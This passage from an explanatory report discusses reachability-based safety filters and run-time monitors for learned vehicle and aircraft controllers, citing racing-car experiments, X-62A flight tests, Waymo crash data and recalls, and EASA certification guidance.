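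The monitor can check whether a way out remains by looking up a precomputed value function or by simulating the fallback manoeuvre from the current state. Simulation avoids the huge grid, but it misses any escape that this particular fallback would not use.

### Switching and filtering

A safety filter can choose the acceptable command closest to the one the learned controller proposed, instead of switching completely at the last safe moment. Many filters also limit how fast the vehicle may use up its safety margin. The braking car's margin is the gap minus v²/10, and it starts at 5 metres. In the last row of the table, the car may lose at most 30 per cent of its margin per step.

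| Arrangement | First 0.1 s | Next 0.1 s | After that |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | accelerates at 2 m/s² | brakes at 6 m/s² | full braking |
| Filter that keeps the margin above zero | accelerates at 2 m/s² | brakes at 1.6 m/s² | full braking |
| Filter that also limits the loss of margin | brakes at 2.2 m/s² | brakes at 3.3 m/s² | braking increases gradually |

The figures are for the worst-case disturbance at every moment. Limiting the loss of safety margin makes the intervention smoother, but it also begins earlier, when the switching rule would still have left the learned controller in charge.

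Caution of this kind can greatly reduce performance. *Winning a Won Game* (2026) compares filters for one-tenth-scale cars, testing each in 1,000 simulated races. A filter trained only to avoid failure kept 98.2 per cent of races safe but allowed one overtake per race, because the car got stuck behind slower opponents. A filter whose value function also included getting ahead and staying there kept 98.0 per cent of races safe, with 9.6 overtakes per race, and finished two laps 14 seconds sooner. Much of the lost performance therefore came from how the designers defined the filter's task, with no measurable gain in safety.

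A fallback can also prevent a vehicle from ever reaching its goal. Kouskoulas, Genin and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Safety in Artificial Intelligence and Reinforcement Learning Systems*, built verified fallback controllers for aircraft collision avoidance and found cases where the learned controller and the fallback could interfere with each other in this way. For example, the learned controller may keep steering towards a gap that the fallback keeps steering away from.

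### Where the burden of proof goes

Engineers no longer have to prove anything about the network, but they do have to prove that the monitor and the fallback work, that the state estimate is accurate, and that the whole calculation finishes on time. The braking car's margin of 1.8 metres is small enough to show how each can fail:

- If the fallback starts a tenth of a second late, the worst push makes the car hit the obstacle at 3.9 m/s.
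- If the sensors overestimate the gap by 2 metres, it hits at 1.5 m/s.
- If worn brakes deliver 5.5 m/s² instead of 6, it hits at 5 m/s.

A monitor can allow for each of these errors, but every allowance makes it intervene sooner. The proof still depends on the model and its disturbance bound.

### A one-tenth-scale racing car

In *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability*, Musau, Hamilton and colleagues (2022) tested a monitor that switches a small racing car from its main controller to a fallback controller when it predicts a possible collision. The car drives at up to 1.5 m/s. Twenty times a second, the monitor computes everywhere the car could go in the next second if it held its current command. If that region touches a wall, an obstacle or the predicted path of another car, the fallback controller takes over. It steers towards the widest gap at no more than 0.3 m/s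 and stops if anything comes within half a metre. The main controller regains control only after 30 acceptable commands in a row, which takes 1.5 seconds.

Musau and colleagues tried three main controllers: one that follows a fixed path, one that steers towards gaps, and a neural network that learned to steer from camera images by imitating the path follower. They ran each through 12 simulated set-ups, five times with the switch and five times without.

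| Main controller | Runs with a collision, no switch | Runs with a collision, switch on |
|---|---|---|
| Path follower | 34 of 60 | 0 of 60 |
| Gap follower | 6 of 60 | 10 of 60 |
| Camera network | 41 of 60 | 12 of 60 |

The switch prevented most of the network's collisions, but it made the gap follower worse. With the switch on, the gap follower collided ten times, all at the lowest speed, 0.5 m/s, in the set-ups with fewer cars. Without the switch, it had no collisions under those conditions. The fallback may have caused the collisions, since it drives more slowly than the opponents' 0.5 m/s and could have got in their way.

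Collisions remained possible for two reasons. The monitor checks only that the current command is safe for one second, not that the fallback controller could still avoid a crash afterwards. Musau and colleagues also did not verify the fallback controller, and they acknowledge that the car can enter a state from which every path leads to a crash. They eliminated the remaining collisions by having the monitor check much further ahead, but the fallback controller then drove the car far more of the time.

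The monitor's main assumption about disturbances was that other cars would hold their speed and direction for a second, with some allowance for measurement error. This was certainly false at times, because those cars were driving around a curved track and had to turn. It is unclear how many of the 22 remaining collisions this explains.

The monitor also raised many false alarms. At 1 m/s among obstacles, it labelled about a third of the gap follower's commands unsafe, although that controller finished all ten of those runs without a collision when the switch was off.

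The more uncertainty the monitor allowed for, the less often the camera network was in control. When the monitor had exact values for the car's parameters and position, the network was in control 80 per cent of the time. This share fell to 63 per cent when the monitor allowed for errors of 20 per cent in the parameters, and to 37 per cent when it allowed for errors of 40 per cent. When the car also had to estimate its position from its sensors, a 45 per cent allowance left the network in control less than 2 per cent of the time.

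The tests on the physical car mainly measured timing. With a limit of 25 milliseconds per check, the small onboard computer took about 10 milliseconds on average and exceeded the limit in at most 0.03 per cent of checks. With a 10-millisecond limit, it ran over in up to 1.6 per cent of checks, or about once every three seconds. Those late results still arrived within the 50-millisecond control period, but the software ran on ordinary Linux, which does not guarantee deadlines.

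### Checking planned trajectories in traffic

Most automated cars plan a path several seconds long, so the monitor can check the plan instead of a single command. In *Online Verification of Automated Road Vehicles Using Reachability Analysis*, Althoff and Dolan (2014) computed every position the car could occupy while following its plan, allowing for bounded sensor noise and disturbances. They also computed every position other road users could occupy at the same time. The plan is safe if the two sets do not overlap at any moment. They demonstrated the method in test drives with an automated vehicle at Carnegie Mellon University.

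Pek and colleagues (2020), in *Using Online Verification to Prevent Autonomous Vehicles from Causing Accidents*, added a fallback to each plan. The car starts a new stretch of its intended path only after the software has found a verified emergency manoeuvre from the end of that stretch, such as braking to a stop in its lane. If the next check fails or takes too long, the car carries out the emergency manoeuvre it already has. In tests on critical urban situations recorded in real traffic, the car executed only safe trajectories, even with a planner that ignored other road users.

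That is strong evidence that the planner itself needs no proof, but weaker evidence about how the car interacts with people, because people in a recording cannot react to it. On the road, they may act differently when the automated car brakes in front of them.

### "Not at fault" safety

Pek and colleagues guarantee legal safety, meaning that the automated car never causes an accident as long as everyone else obeys the traffic rules. The rules serve as the disturbance bound because they let the software assume, for example, that oncoming drivers stay on their own side and that drivers facing a red light stop. These assumptions make the other cars' reachable sets small enough for the automated car to drive between them.

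If another driver breaks a traffic rule, the original proof no longer covers the situation. Once the violation is visible, verification software can stop assuming that the driver will follow that rule and predict everything their car could physically do, but by then there may be no safe path left. Musau and colleagues make the same point about a car that swerves abruptly, and add that ruling out such situations completely would require looking infinitely far ahead. An emergency stop also has limits, because a stationary car can still be hit from behind.

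Suppose an automated car approaches a green light at 14 m/s while a driver on the cross street approaches a red light at the same speed, and both are the same distance from the point where their paths cross. The other driver would need 24.5 metres to stop with ordinary braking at 4 m/s², or 12.25 metres with emergency braking at 8 m/s². If the software waits to brake until even emergency braking could not stop the other car in time, the automated car is also only 12.25 metres from the crossing point. Braking at 6 m/s², it reaches that point at 7 m/s, while the other car is still passing through.

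A careful driver would have become suspicious at 24.5 metres, when the other car failed to slow down. Braking then would have stopped the automated car with 8 metres to spare. The physics is the same in both versions, and the automated car is not at fault in either. Critics therefore consider the guarantee too weak, as they do with RSS, because it determines who is to blame without preventing the crash.

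The guarantee is still useful because it gives engineers a definite condition to prove. They can also add a second layer that brakes early when another driver looks likely to break a rule, but the evidence for that layer has to come from observed behaviour.

*On Infusing Reachability-Based Safety Assurance Within Planning Frameworks for Human-Robot Vehicle Interactions* (Leung, Schmerling and colleagues, 2020) describes a controller that does not rely on traffic rules. It ran 100 times a second on a full-size steer-by-wire car at Stanford and kept an escape manoeuvre available whatever the other car did next. In the experiments, two cars started side by side and had to swap lanes within a limited distance. The automated car avoided collisions even when the other driver was careless or tried to collide. The disturbance was the other car's driving, and the assumed bound covered that car's possible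 manoeuvres, so aggressive driving alone did not exceed it.

This stronger guarantee was feasible because there was only one other car. Sahin, Yazoglu and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Conditioned Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability for Adaptive Safety Filtering*, note that earlier reachability filters on full-size cars used grids with few state variables and operated in ordinary driving, well below the limits of tyre grip.

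### Full-size cars near the limit of grip

Dallas, Lew and colleagues (2026) moved to harder driving by replacing the grid with a learned value function. In *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle*, they put a filter of this kind between a human driver and a custom electric car with a motor at each wheel. The driver raced around an oval whose turns had a radius of 12 metres, and the filter had to keep the car within 3 metres of the centre line. Each calculation took the filter about 3 milliseconds.

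The filter slowed the car from 13.5 m/s on the straights to 9.7 m/s before the turns, and changed the steering by up to 0.6 radians (34 degrees) near the edge. The car stayed on the track throughout. In one turn the driver steered too little, and in a simulation of the same inputs without the filter, the car left the track.

The filter's model contains no disturbance term, so no proof covered differences between the real tyres and the model. The car stayed on the track because of margin and constant correction. The learned function was also imperfect. In their simulated comparison of training methods, Dallas and colleagues report a failure rate of 8 per cent even after the longest training.

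Sahin and colleagues did include disturbances, and their value function allows for unexpected turning and sideways motion. At 13 m/s, the setting they used with an automatic racing controller allows for a sideways disturbance of up to 2.5 m/s. The value function has eight state variables and takes the road's friction coefficient as an input, so one network works for many surfaces.

A professional driver then tried to force a full-size electric car out of a marked corridor on dry pavement. The car reached 20.8 m/s and accelerations close to 1 g but stayed inside the corridor in every session. The filter changed the driver's commands 84 per cent of the time. Near the edge of the safe set, the filter often steered in the opposite direction from the driver.

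"Inside" refers to the car's centre of gravity. The corridor at the test site extended 3.4 metres to each side, so a car 1.8 metres wide could have the wheels on one side almost a metre over the line and still count as inside. A road test would need a stricter definition.

Sahin and colleagues also gave the filter the wrong friction value on purpose. The surface had a coefficient of 0.92, and the car stayed in the corridor with the filter set to 0.80, 0.85, 0.92 or 1.00. They tried larger errors only in simulation:

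| True friction | Friction assumed by the filter | Runs that left the corridor |
|---|---|---|
| 0.92 | 0.92 | 0% |
| 0.92 | 0.72 | 40% |
| 0.92 | 1.12 | 43% |
| 0.72 | 0.92 | 73% |
| 0.72 | 0.52 | 17% |

If the filter overestimates grip, it intervenes too late. Underestimating grip also causes failures, because corrections planned for a slippery road can take the car out of the corridor on a road with more grip. Assuming the lowest plausible friction is therefore not automatically safe. For a bound to be sound, the assumed range of friction must contain the true value, and one control strategy must work for the whole range. Sahin and colleagues tried a version that took the worst result over a friction range of plus or minus 10 per cent, and it had no failures in simulation when the range was centred on the true friction.

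These simulations ran each combination 30 times. Thirty successes in 30 runs show, with 95 per cent confidence, only that the failure rate is below about 10 per cent. On the real car, measured accelerations differed from the model's predicted limits by up to 3.2 m/s², about a third of g. The car stayed in the corridor, but the experiment did not convert that difference into the terms of the disturbance bound, so it does not show whether the bound held. Sahin and colleagues treat the learned function as uncertified.

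### Learned pilots on the X-62A

The X-62A, or VISTA, is a two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force Test Pilot School has modified so that experimental software can fly it. Learned pilots have flown it since late 2022, protected by a safety system that engineers proved in the late 1990s and did not change for them. According to The Air Current, the system has more than 200 "safety trips" that monitor limits on the aircraft. When the aircraft approaches a limit, the system disengages the experimental controller, stabilizes the aircraft and hands it to a human safety pilot.

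The learned pilots trained in billions of simulations, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*. DARPA (2023), the US defence research agency that ran the programme, found no major problems in the first flights but "some differences" from the simulations. By September 2023 the X-62A was flying mock dogfights against a crewed F-16. The two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour, according to Edwards Air Force Base. If that was the closing speed, they would have covered the distance between them in about 1.1 seconds.

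The safety pilots did not have to intervene in the dogfights, according to FlightGlobal. That is encouraging about the learned pilots, but it is weak evidence that the protection works, because a backup is not tested when it isn't needed. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022), a hazard analysis for a planned formation flight, sensibly calls for separate flights in which a scripted controller tests the collision avoidance and the geofence (a boundary in the air that the aircraft must not cross), as well as flights with the network.

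Later tests have kept people as the final safeguard. The Aviationist's *Lockheed Martin Tests Missile Evasion AI on X-62 VISTA* (2026) describes a learned controller that flew practice missile evasions on the X-62A in 2026, with test pilots on board who could disengage it.

### A mathematical filter in flight

A filter with a mathematical safety argument has also flown on the X-62A, but with a human pilot at the controls. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) reports 14 test points over five flights in September 2024. The pilot deliberately tried to exceed limits on altitude, g-force and position.

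Their filter repeatedly simulates a backup manoeuvre, a level 180-degree turn, and finds the smallest safety margin h along it. It then blends the two commands:

command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command, with λ = e^(−βh).

The constant β sets how early the blending begins. λ is close to zero far from any limit, where the pilot flies normally, and reaches 1 at the boundary, where the backup has full control. With λ at 0.75, if the pilot commands a left roll at 20 degrees per second and the backup commands a right roll at the same rate, the aircraft rolls right at 10 degrees per second.

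The filter kept the aircraft inside the geofence and within its altitude limits of 18,700 and 22,700 feet. The software correctly kept the commanded g-force within its limits of 0.2 and 4 g, but the measured g-force exceeded them by fractions of a g because the real actuators behave in a more complicated way than the simple delay in the model. The model allowed for no such error, so the disturbance exceeded its assumed bound. The consequences were minor because the overshoot was small and the limits were well within what the aircraft and pilot could stand. Singletary and colleagues propose an extra margin or a better actuator model.

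The tests also revealed drawbacks. The filter intervened relatively far from the altitude floor, and the aircraft bobbed up and down when the pilot kept pushing towards the floor. A stronger blend would reduce the bobbing but leave the pilot less control. In some tests the aircraft lost speed rapidly. The filter could not prevent this because it did not control airspeed or limit the angles involved.

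The model omits wind entirely, which is more serious. At 200 m/s and a bank of 60 degrees, the backup turn has a radius of about 2.4 kilometres, and the aircraft takes 18 seconds to turn parallel to a fence it approaches head-on. A steady wind of 20 m/s towards the fence would carry it another 370 metres in that time. The filter would correct part of this drift because it keeps updating its calculation from the measured position, but the proof does not cover the rest.

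*Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) tests a related filter in simulation with a neural network as the main controller. The simulation uses a detailed model of the X-62A based on flight data and includes another aircraft ahead. The filter kept the simulated aircraft safe. In principle, the filter should work equally well whether a person or a network issues the commands, but a network can change its commands much faster than a pilot, and the simple actuator model is least accurate for rapid changes.

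## Safety records of vehicles in service

The X-62A's protections have flown for a limited number of test hours, but ordinary F-16s have carried a narrower safety filter, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), since 2014. Auto GCAS takes over when the aircraft is about to hit the ground. It is a conventional algorithm that neither contains nor supervises a learned controller. It overrides the pilot, who fills the role of the unverified controller and may have blacked out in a hard turn or be focused on a target.

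### An automatic pull-up

Auto GCAS repeatedly predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it rolled upright and pulled up at about 5 g. It compares that path with a stored map of the terrain and starts the maneuver when the path is about to meet the ground.

In a simplified calculation, an aircraft diving at 30 degrees and 250 m/s loses 125 metres of height a second. If it pulls 5 g, or about 4 g after subtracting gravity, it follows an arc with a radius of 1,600 metres and loses about 210 metres before levelling out. If it starts upside down and takes two seconds to roll upright, it loses another 250 metres first. The recovery must therefore begin no lower than about 460 metres, less than four seconds before the aircraft would hit the ground. If the aircraft can pull only 4 g, it needs another 70 metres.

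A bigger margin would cover such errors, but fighter pilots fly low on purpose, and they will want to switch off a system that takes control during an intended manoeuvre. The designers therefore ranked avoiding the ground third, after doing no harm and not impeding the pilot. If pilots object to any recovery that begins more than 1.5 seconds before it is needed, the margin in the dive above is limited to about 190 metres, which must cover all the errors in the map, the navigation and the model of the aircraft.

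The US Air Force credits Auto GCAS with saving more than ten pilots. In 2016, a student pilot over Arizona blacked out in a hard turn, and the system pulled the aircraft out of the dive that followed. These rescues are better evidence for a backup than the X-62A's dogfights, which never required one. Calculating a success rate would also require the number of crashes the system failed to prevent.

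Auto GCAS does not detect other aircraft, and it cannot save the aircraft it is installed on if that aircraft is out of control or too slow to pull up. Its task is also easier because the ground doesn't move, so the designers never had to decide what worst-case motion to assume.

### 271 million driverless miles

Cars have nothing quite like this record of individual saves, but they have far more mileage. Waymo runs driverless taxis in several American cities and provides more than half a million rides a week. By the end of June 2026 its cars had covered 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. Waymo compares their crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas:

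| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

The first row represents about 180 injury crashes, compared with a little over 1,000 expected from human drivers. The last row is based on about three crashes, compared with an expected 58. With so few crashes, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 85 to 99 per cent because of chance alone.

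Waymo's crash counts come from reports that it must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). The human figures come from police records and mileage estimates for the same counties, excluding freeways and giving more weight to the districts where Waymo drives most. Both rates count crashed vehicles rather than crashes, because the human mileage includes both vehicles when two human drivers collide. The method follows *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, a peer-reviewed study by Kusano, Scanlon and other Waymo researchers that covered 56.7 million miles.

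Police never hear about an estimated 32 per cent of injury crashes, so Waymo adjusts the human injury rate upward to account for them. The true share probably varies from city to city. Without the adjustment, Waymo's cars would still have had about 74 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers. The airbag comparison, which has no such correction, shows an 82 per cent reduction.

The choice of human benchmark matters more. Waymo's injury rate varies only from 0.52 to 0.86 per million miles across its five cities, while the human rate ranges from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. The reduction is 90 per cent in San Francisco but 65 per cent in Los Angeles. The overall 82 per cent reduction is an average for this mix of cities and a poor forecast for a new city.

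The benchmark also includes drunk drivers, distracted drivers and old cars. Waymo replies that it is measuring its effect on roads as they are. It cites research with the insurer Swiss Re, which found that over 25 million miles Waymo's cars had 92 per cent fewer bodily injury claims than all drivers and 90 per cent fewer than drivers of recent models, so newer cars explain little of the gap. Nobody has good enough mileage data to exclude the drunk and distracted drivers, and the comparison also does not adjust for time of day.

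In its own study, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo's robotaxis and 4.06 for human drivers, over about 50 million miles, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Hughes (2026) is sceptical in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, arguing that crash data for automated vehicles is much harder to sort through than data for human drivers. Waymo also quotes the institute's research chief under the heading of research partners. Still, a second analysis that also favours Waymo makes it unlikely that the company's record-keeping explains the whole difference.

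The crash rates are evidence about the whole service, including remote staff, so they don't isolate the contribution of any onboard safety check. On its safety data page, Waymo describes how it approves each software release against acceptance criteria and a safety case, and how remote staff can give a car extra information in unusual situations. It does not describe there how a car checks a planned trajectory before following it, or what such a check assumes about other drivers. Because Waymo has not stated a disturbance bound, the crash rates can't confirm one.

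### Into the closed lanes

Crash counts also miss dangerous driving that doesn't cause a collision. According to a news report on thevergetoday.pages.dev (2026), a Waymo car blocked an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin, and such delays rarely appear in the federal crash data. The freeway incidents of 2026 are a larger example.

Waymo began offering freeway rides in California in November 2025. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) contains Waymo's account of what went wrong the following spring. In April, its cars entered planned construction zones in Phoenix six times after driving past ramp closure signs they had not recognized. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane. Waymo attributes this to the cars failing to recognize the construction zone, "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance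 of other freeway hazards", or both.

Waymo restricted freeway driving and changed the software to recognize construction zones better, rank them higher among hazards and slow down when the car might be in one. Every driverless car had the update by June 29. But *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight more closed-lane incidents between October 1 and November 6, and another three on November 9.

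On November 11, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways as an "imminent hazard to public safety". *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that the department acted because three cars had entered a closure on Route 101 on November 5 and another had tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides in all its markets, for the second time that year.

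Two recalls followed, each covering 4,488 vehicles. One concerned the closed lanes and still had no permanent fix at the end of November, so the cars stayed off freeways. The other concerned cars that did not stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand, a problem Waymo had fixed before it filed the recall.

Waymo says the eleven autumn freeway incidents caused no collisions or injuries, but so few incidents offer only weak reassurance. Even if each one had carried a 23 per cent chance of a collision, there would have been about a 6 per cent chance of no collisions in all eleven.

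The ban is also consistent with the 82 per cent figure, because that comparison leaves out freeways. Waymo built its record on other roads before extending the service to freeways.

### Which assumption failed

Two earlier recalls also show situations in which such systems have failed. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) covers cars that stopped for a school bus, then moved off while the bus's red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was out. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) covers cars on faster roads that slowed when they detected a possibly impassable flooded lane, but did not necessarily stop.

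The filings describe causes briefly, so sorting them by the assumption that failed takes some judgement.

| Failure | Assumption that failed | Could a reachability proof have caught it? |
|---|---|---|
| Drove past ramp closure signs | sensing | no, it would have treated the ramp as open |
| Drove between cones | sensing, definition of "unsafe" | yes, if the car saw the cones and the closed lane counted as unsafe |
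| Tried to pass police holding back traffic | definition of "unsafe" | only if passing them counted as unsafe |
| Moved off against police hand signals | sensing or definition of "unsafe" | only if the car read the signals correctly |
| Moved off beside a school bus | probably definition of "unsafe" | yes, if the car detected the lights and the rule was included |
| Slowed but did not stop for a flood | definition of "unsafe", then the motion model | yes, if the flooded lane counted as unsafe |

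The flood is the simplest case for reachability analysis. The car has detected an obstacle at a known distance and, like the braking car, has to stop before reaching it. A monitor that treated deep water as a wall would have rejected any plan that left too little room to brake. Once the car is in the water, its tyres may lose their grip, and equations fitted to a wet road no longer describe its motion.

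The cones are harder to cover with a proof. A proof requires a region that the car may never enter, but Waymo's explanation suggests that its software weighs hazards against one another. If the car must choose between a closed lane and debris in its own lane, a strict rule may leave it no permitted path. A backward calculation could at least find the last point from which the car can still stop before reaching either.

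Waymo's immediate response to both problems was to shrink the operational design domain. It took the cars off freeways, and for the floods it tightened its weather limits and updated its maps, according to NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026). This is a good response, and a proof about a limited set of conditions would also require it.

No case in the table clearly involves a disturbance larger than its assumed bound. The X-62A, whose actuators let the measured g-force overshoot its limits, remains the only clear example of an error in a motion model. But this may only reflect which problems lead to recalls, since a recall deals with behaviour that recurs and that the manufacturer can correct. When another driver brakes harder than anyone assumed, the result is more likely to be recorded as a single crash than to lead to a recall.

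Waymo's cars had 96 per cent fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections than the human benchmark, but only 48 per cent fewer front-to-rear ones. The 88 front-to-rear crashes make up nearly half of all its injury crashes. In many of them, another driver may have run into the back of the Waymo car, which a "not at fault" proof does not rule out. Waymo doesn't publish who was at fault, so checking this would require comparing the speeds, gaps and braking recorded in each crash with the limits that the software assumed.

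### How much the miles can prove

By coincidence, Waymo's mileage has almost reached Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles for matching the human death rate. That figure requires a record without a single death, and each death raises the distance needed:

| Deaths so far | Miles needed for the same claim |
|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million |
| 1 | 435 million |
| 2 | 578 million |
| 3 | 711 million |

Waymo does not report deaths separately, and says it has not yet driven far enough for a statistically significant result. The national death rate used in these figures is also only a rough comparison for taxis that drive mostly on city streets.

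Aviation's targets are much harder to confirm from service records. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a system fails less than once in a billion hours, engineers need three billion hours without a failure. If Waymo's cars averaged 20 miles an hour, they have driven about 14 million hours in total. Even with no failures of any kind, that record would only bound the failure rate at about one in 4.5 million hours.

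Butler and Finelli also rejected the shortcut of having separate teams write several versions of the software and using the majority output. Programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult cases, so the versions may not fail independently. If they did, two versions that each failed once in 100,000 hours would hardly ever fail together, but showing independence at such low rates would take as much testing as the original claim. Independence is also doubtful for a learned controller and its monitor when both rely on one camera.

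### New software, old miles

All these calculations treat the miles as a test of one system, but Waymo keeps changing its software. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that this makes it difficult to draw firm conclusions from the record. Waymo answers that recent miles make up most of the total because its fleet has grown so fast, and that splitting the data by release would leave too little for each one. It also points out that researchers routinely pool data from different manufacturers' systems when they study features such as automatic emergency braking.

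Pooling data across software versions is reasonable for estimating how much harm the service has prevented so far, but it is less useful for judging the next version. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) shows how quickly the software changes. In May 2025, Waymo recalled 1,212 vehicles running software older than its release of 7 November 2024.

Whether crash records can reveal that a software update made the cars more dangerous depends on how common the harm is. Suppose the fleet drives 4 million miles a week and gets new software every six weeks, so each version covers 24 million miles. At Waymo's average rate, a version would have about 16 injury crashes. If an update doubled that rate, there would be about 32, and the company would notice. Serious-injury crashes are much rarer, with about 0.27 expected per version. Doubling their rate would raise the chance of seeing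 at least one from 23 to 41 per cent, so a version twice as dangerous would most likely be replaced before it caused any.

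## How regulators and standards treat reachability evidence

Crash records build up too slowly to show that a new software version is safe before its release, so regulators must rely on other evidence. No authority appears to have accepted a reachability proof as evidence for a learned controller so far. Certification files are often confidential, so there may be an unpublished exception. An exception is unlikely for aircraft, because European guidance excludes the most critical functions and did not cover reinforcement learning until this year's draft.

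The relevant documents differ in legal force. Manufacturers must obey the law, but a proposed rule has no force until an authority adopts it. Guidance describes the evidence an authority expects to accept. A voluntary standard records what an industry committee has agreed, but it can become almost compulsory in practice. For example, DO-178C is voluntary, but EASA and the FAA both recognize it as a way to comply with the law, and few manufacturers try another.

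### Europe's proposed rules for aircraft

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act is binding, but its requirements for high-risk systems apply to aircraft through aviation's own rules. EASA published its first proposal for such rules, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025 (EASA, 2026). The proposal covers AI that assists people (Level 1) and AI that acts under human oversight (Level 2). Comments closed in March 2026. According to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026), EASA had still not published its responses in September, and a second proposal will apply the general framework to individual areas of aviation.

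Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that EASA's proposal covers supervised and unsupervised learning, with reinforcement learning to follow later. Imitation learning is supervised because every example comes with the right answer, so the proposal would cover a network that imitates the ACAS Xu table, but not yet one that learned collision avoidance by trial and error.

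EASA also wants to limit how critical a learned system can be. Aircraft components are graded from level A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to level E, where it has no effect on safety. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer) reports that EASA will at first accept no learned component at level A or B. Flight controls and collision avoidance usually belong to those levels, so applicants cannot yet offer a proof for the functions that would gain most from one.

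The exclusion could reasonably be narrower. In *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, a presentation from the aerospace supplier Collins, Cofer (2023) proposed allowing small networks at any level, including A, if their inputs are a few well-defined numbers and formal methods or very dense testing can rule out unintended behaviour. Networks that process images would remain excluded for now. No regulator has adopted this proposal.

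EASA's position also weakens one practical advantage of run-time assurance. Engineers can sometimes assign a conventional aircraft component a lower assurance level if an independent component guards against its failures. Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that EASA does not allow this reduction for learned components. A proved monitor and fallback can therefore make an aircraft safer without making its network easier to approve. This restriction makes sense when the monitor and the network depend on the same camera, but it is harder to justify when the monitor has its own sensors.

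Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* quotes EASA as saying that certified systems may not learn during operation. Developers would retrain them offline and introduce each update through a documented change process. Operators would also have to define measurable performance indicators and watch for deviations in service. In an assurance case, this monitoring could serve as a check on the assumptions behind a proof.

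### Formal methods in EASA's guidance

Until the rules are ready, EASA applies its concept papers to certification projects through special conditions. EASA published the current version, Issue 02, in March 2024. It lists objectives for each stage of development and suggests how an applicant might meet them.

For robustness in adverse conditions, EASA describes formal methods as "promising" but, in the current state of research, "limited to local evaluations". ISO/IEC (2023), a voluntary standard on formal methods for neural networks, distinguishes local properties, which concern inputs near one example, from global properties, which cover every allowed input. A local property might concern every rotation of one picture of a car by up to five degrees.

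EASA's assessment is fair for cameras, but it was already too pessimistic for small controllers in 2024, because the 2019 VerticalCAS proof had covered every encounter in its model. ISO/IEC also includes reachability analysis among its methods, and defines reachability in terms of the states an AI agent can reach in a given environment, not just the network's outputs.

EASA gives formal methods a firmer role when developers convert a trained network into onboard software. The applicant must show that the conversion preserved the network's important properties, and EASA expects this to require specific methods, such as formal ones. A reachability proof for the trained network needs the same check before it can be applied to the onboard software.

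Another objective calls for a numerical limit on how much worse the network could perform in operation than in development. EASA gives a standard formula from statistical learning theory. With probability 1 − δ, the gap between the two error rates is less than

√[(d ln(2n/d) + ln(1/δ)) / n],

where n is the number of training examples and d, the VC dimension, measures how flexible the family of networks is. If d is 10,000, a million examples guarantee only that the two error rates differ by less than about 23 percentage points. Reducing the gap to one point takes about 1.25 billion examples. EASA acknowledges that such limits are often too loose for neural networks and suggests deriving them from a large separate test set instead. Even a tight limit would concern the average error, whereas a reachability proof needs the largest one.

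Most of these objectives concern the network's outputs. A proof about the closed loop fits better one stage later, when engineers verify the whole system and complete its safety assessment. EASA expects traditional methods to cover that stage, so an applicant with a reachability proof would have to negotiate the proof's role. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, 2026) notes that no regulatory guidelines yet specify which tools and methods to use for the new objectives.

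In June 2026, EASA released a draft of Issue 03 that adds reinforcement learning and advanced automation (Level 3), where the human may be remote or absent. The consultation ended on 12 August. The draft is the first EASA guidance to cover reinforcement learning, which was used to train many of the controllers that researchers have verified, but it is not yet final or binding.

### ForMuLA

The most direct official study of formal proof for learned systems is *Formal Methods use for Learning Assurance* (ForMuLA), which EASA and Collins published in April 2023. Its test case is a network that estimates the remaining useful life of mechanical bearings in airborne equipment, so that engineers on the ground can plan maintenance.

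According to Cofer, the project checked three properties of the network. Stability means small changes to the input cause only small changes in the output. Robustness concerns inputs near the edge of the operational design domain. Monotonicity means the output moves in a consistent direction; for example, a worse wear reading never lengthens the bearing's estimated life.

EASA announced that the project had identified some formal methods as "efficient means of compliance" for objectives in its concept paper. This is an encouraging research finding, but it is not a product approval. The report does not recommend a particular tool, and EASA concluded that the tools must handle larger networks before applicants can use them widely. Ladner and colleagues still included three of the bearing networks among their benchmarks in 2026.

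ForMuLA also did not cover closed-loop control. A bearing estimate does not steer anything, so the study had no plant to model and no disturbance to bound. EASA had already launched another research project, MLEAP, in 2022 and planned to use ForMuLA's findings in it. EASA reports that MLEAP's three test cases were speech recognition for air traffic control, the inspection of aircraft for damage, and ACAS Xu, which is closer to vehicle control than ForMuLA's bearing estimate.

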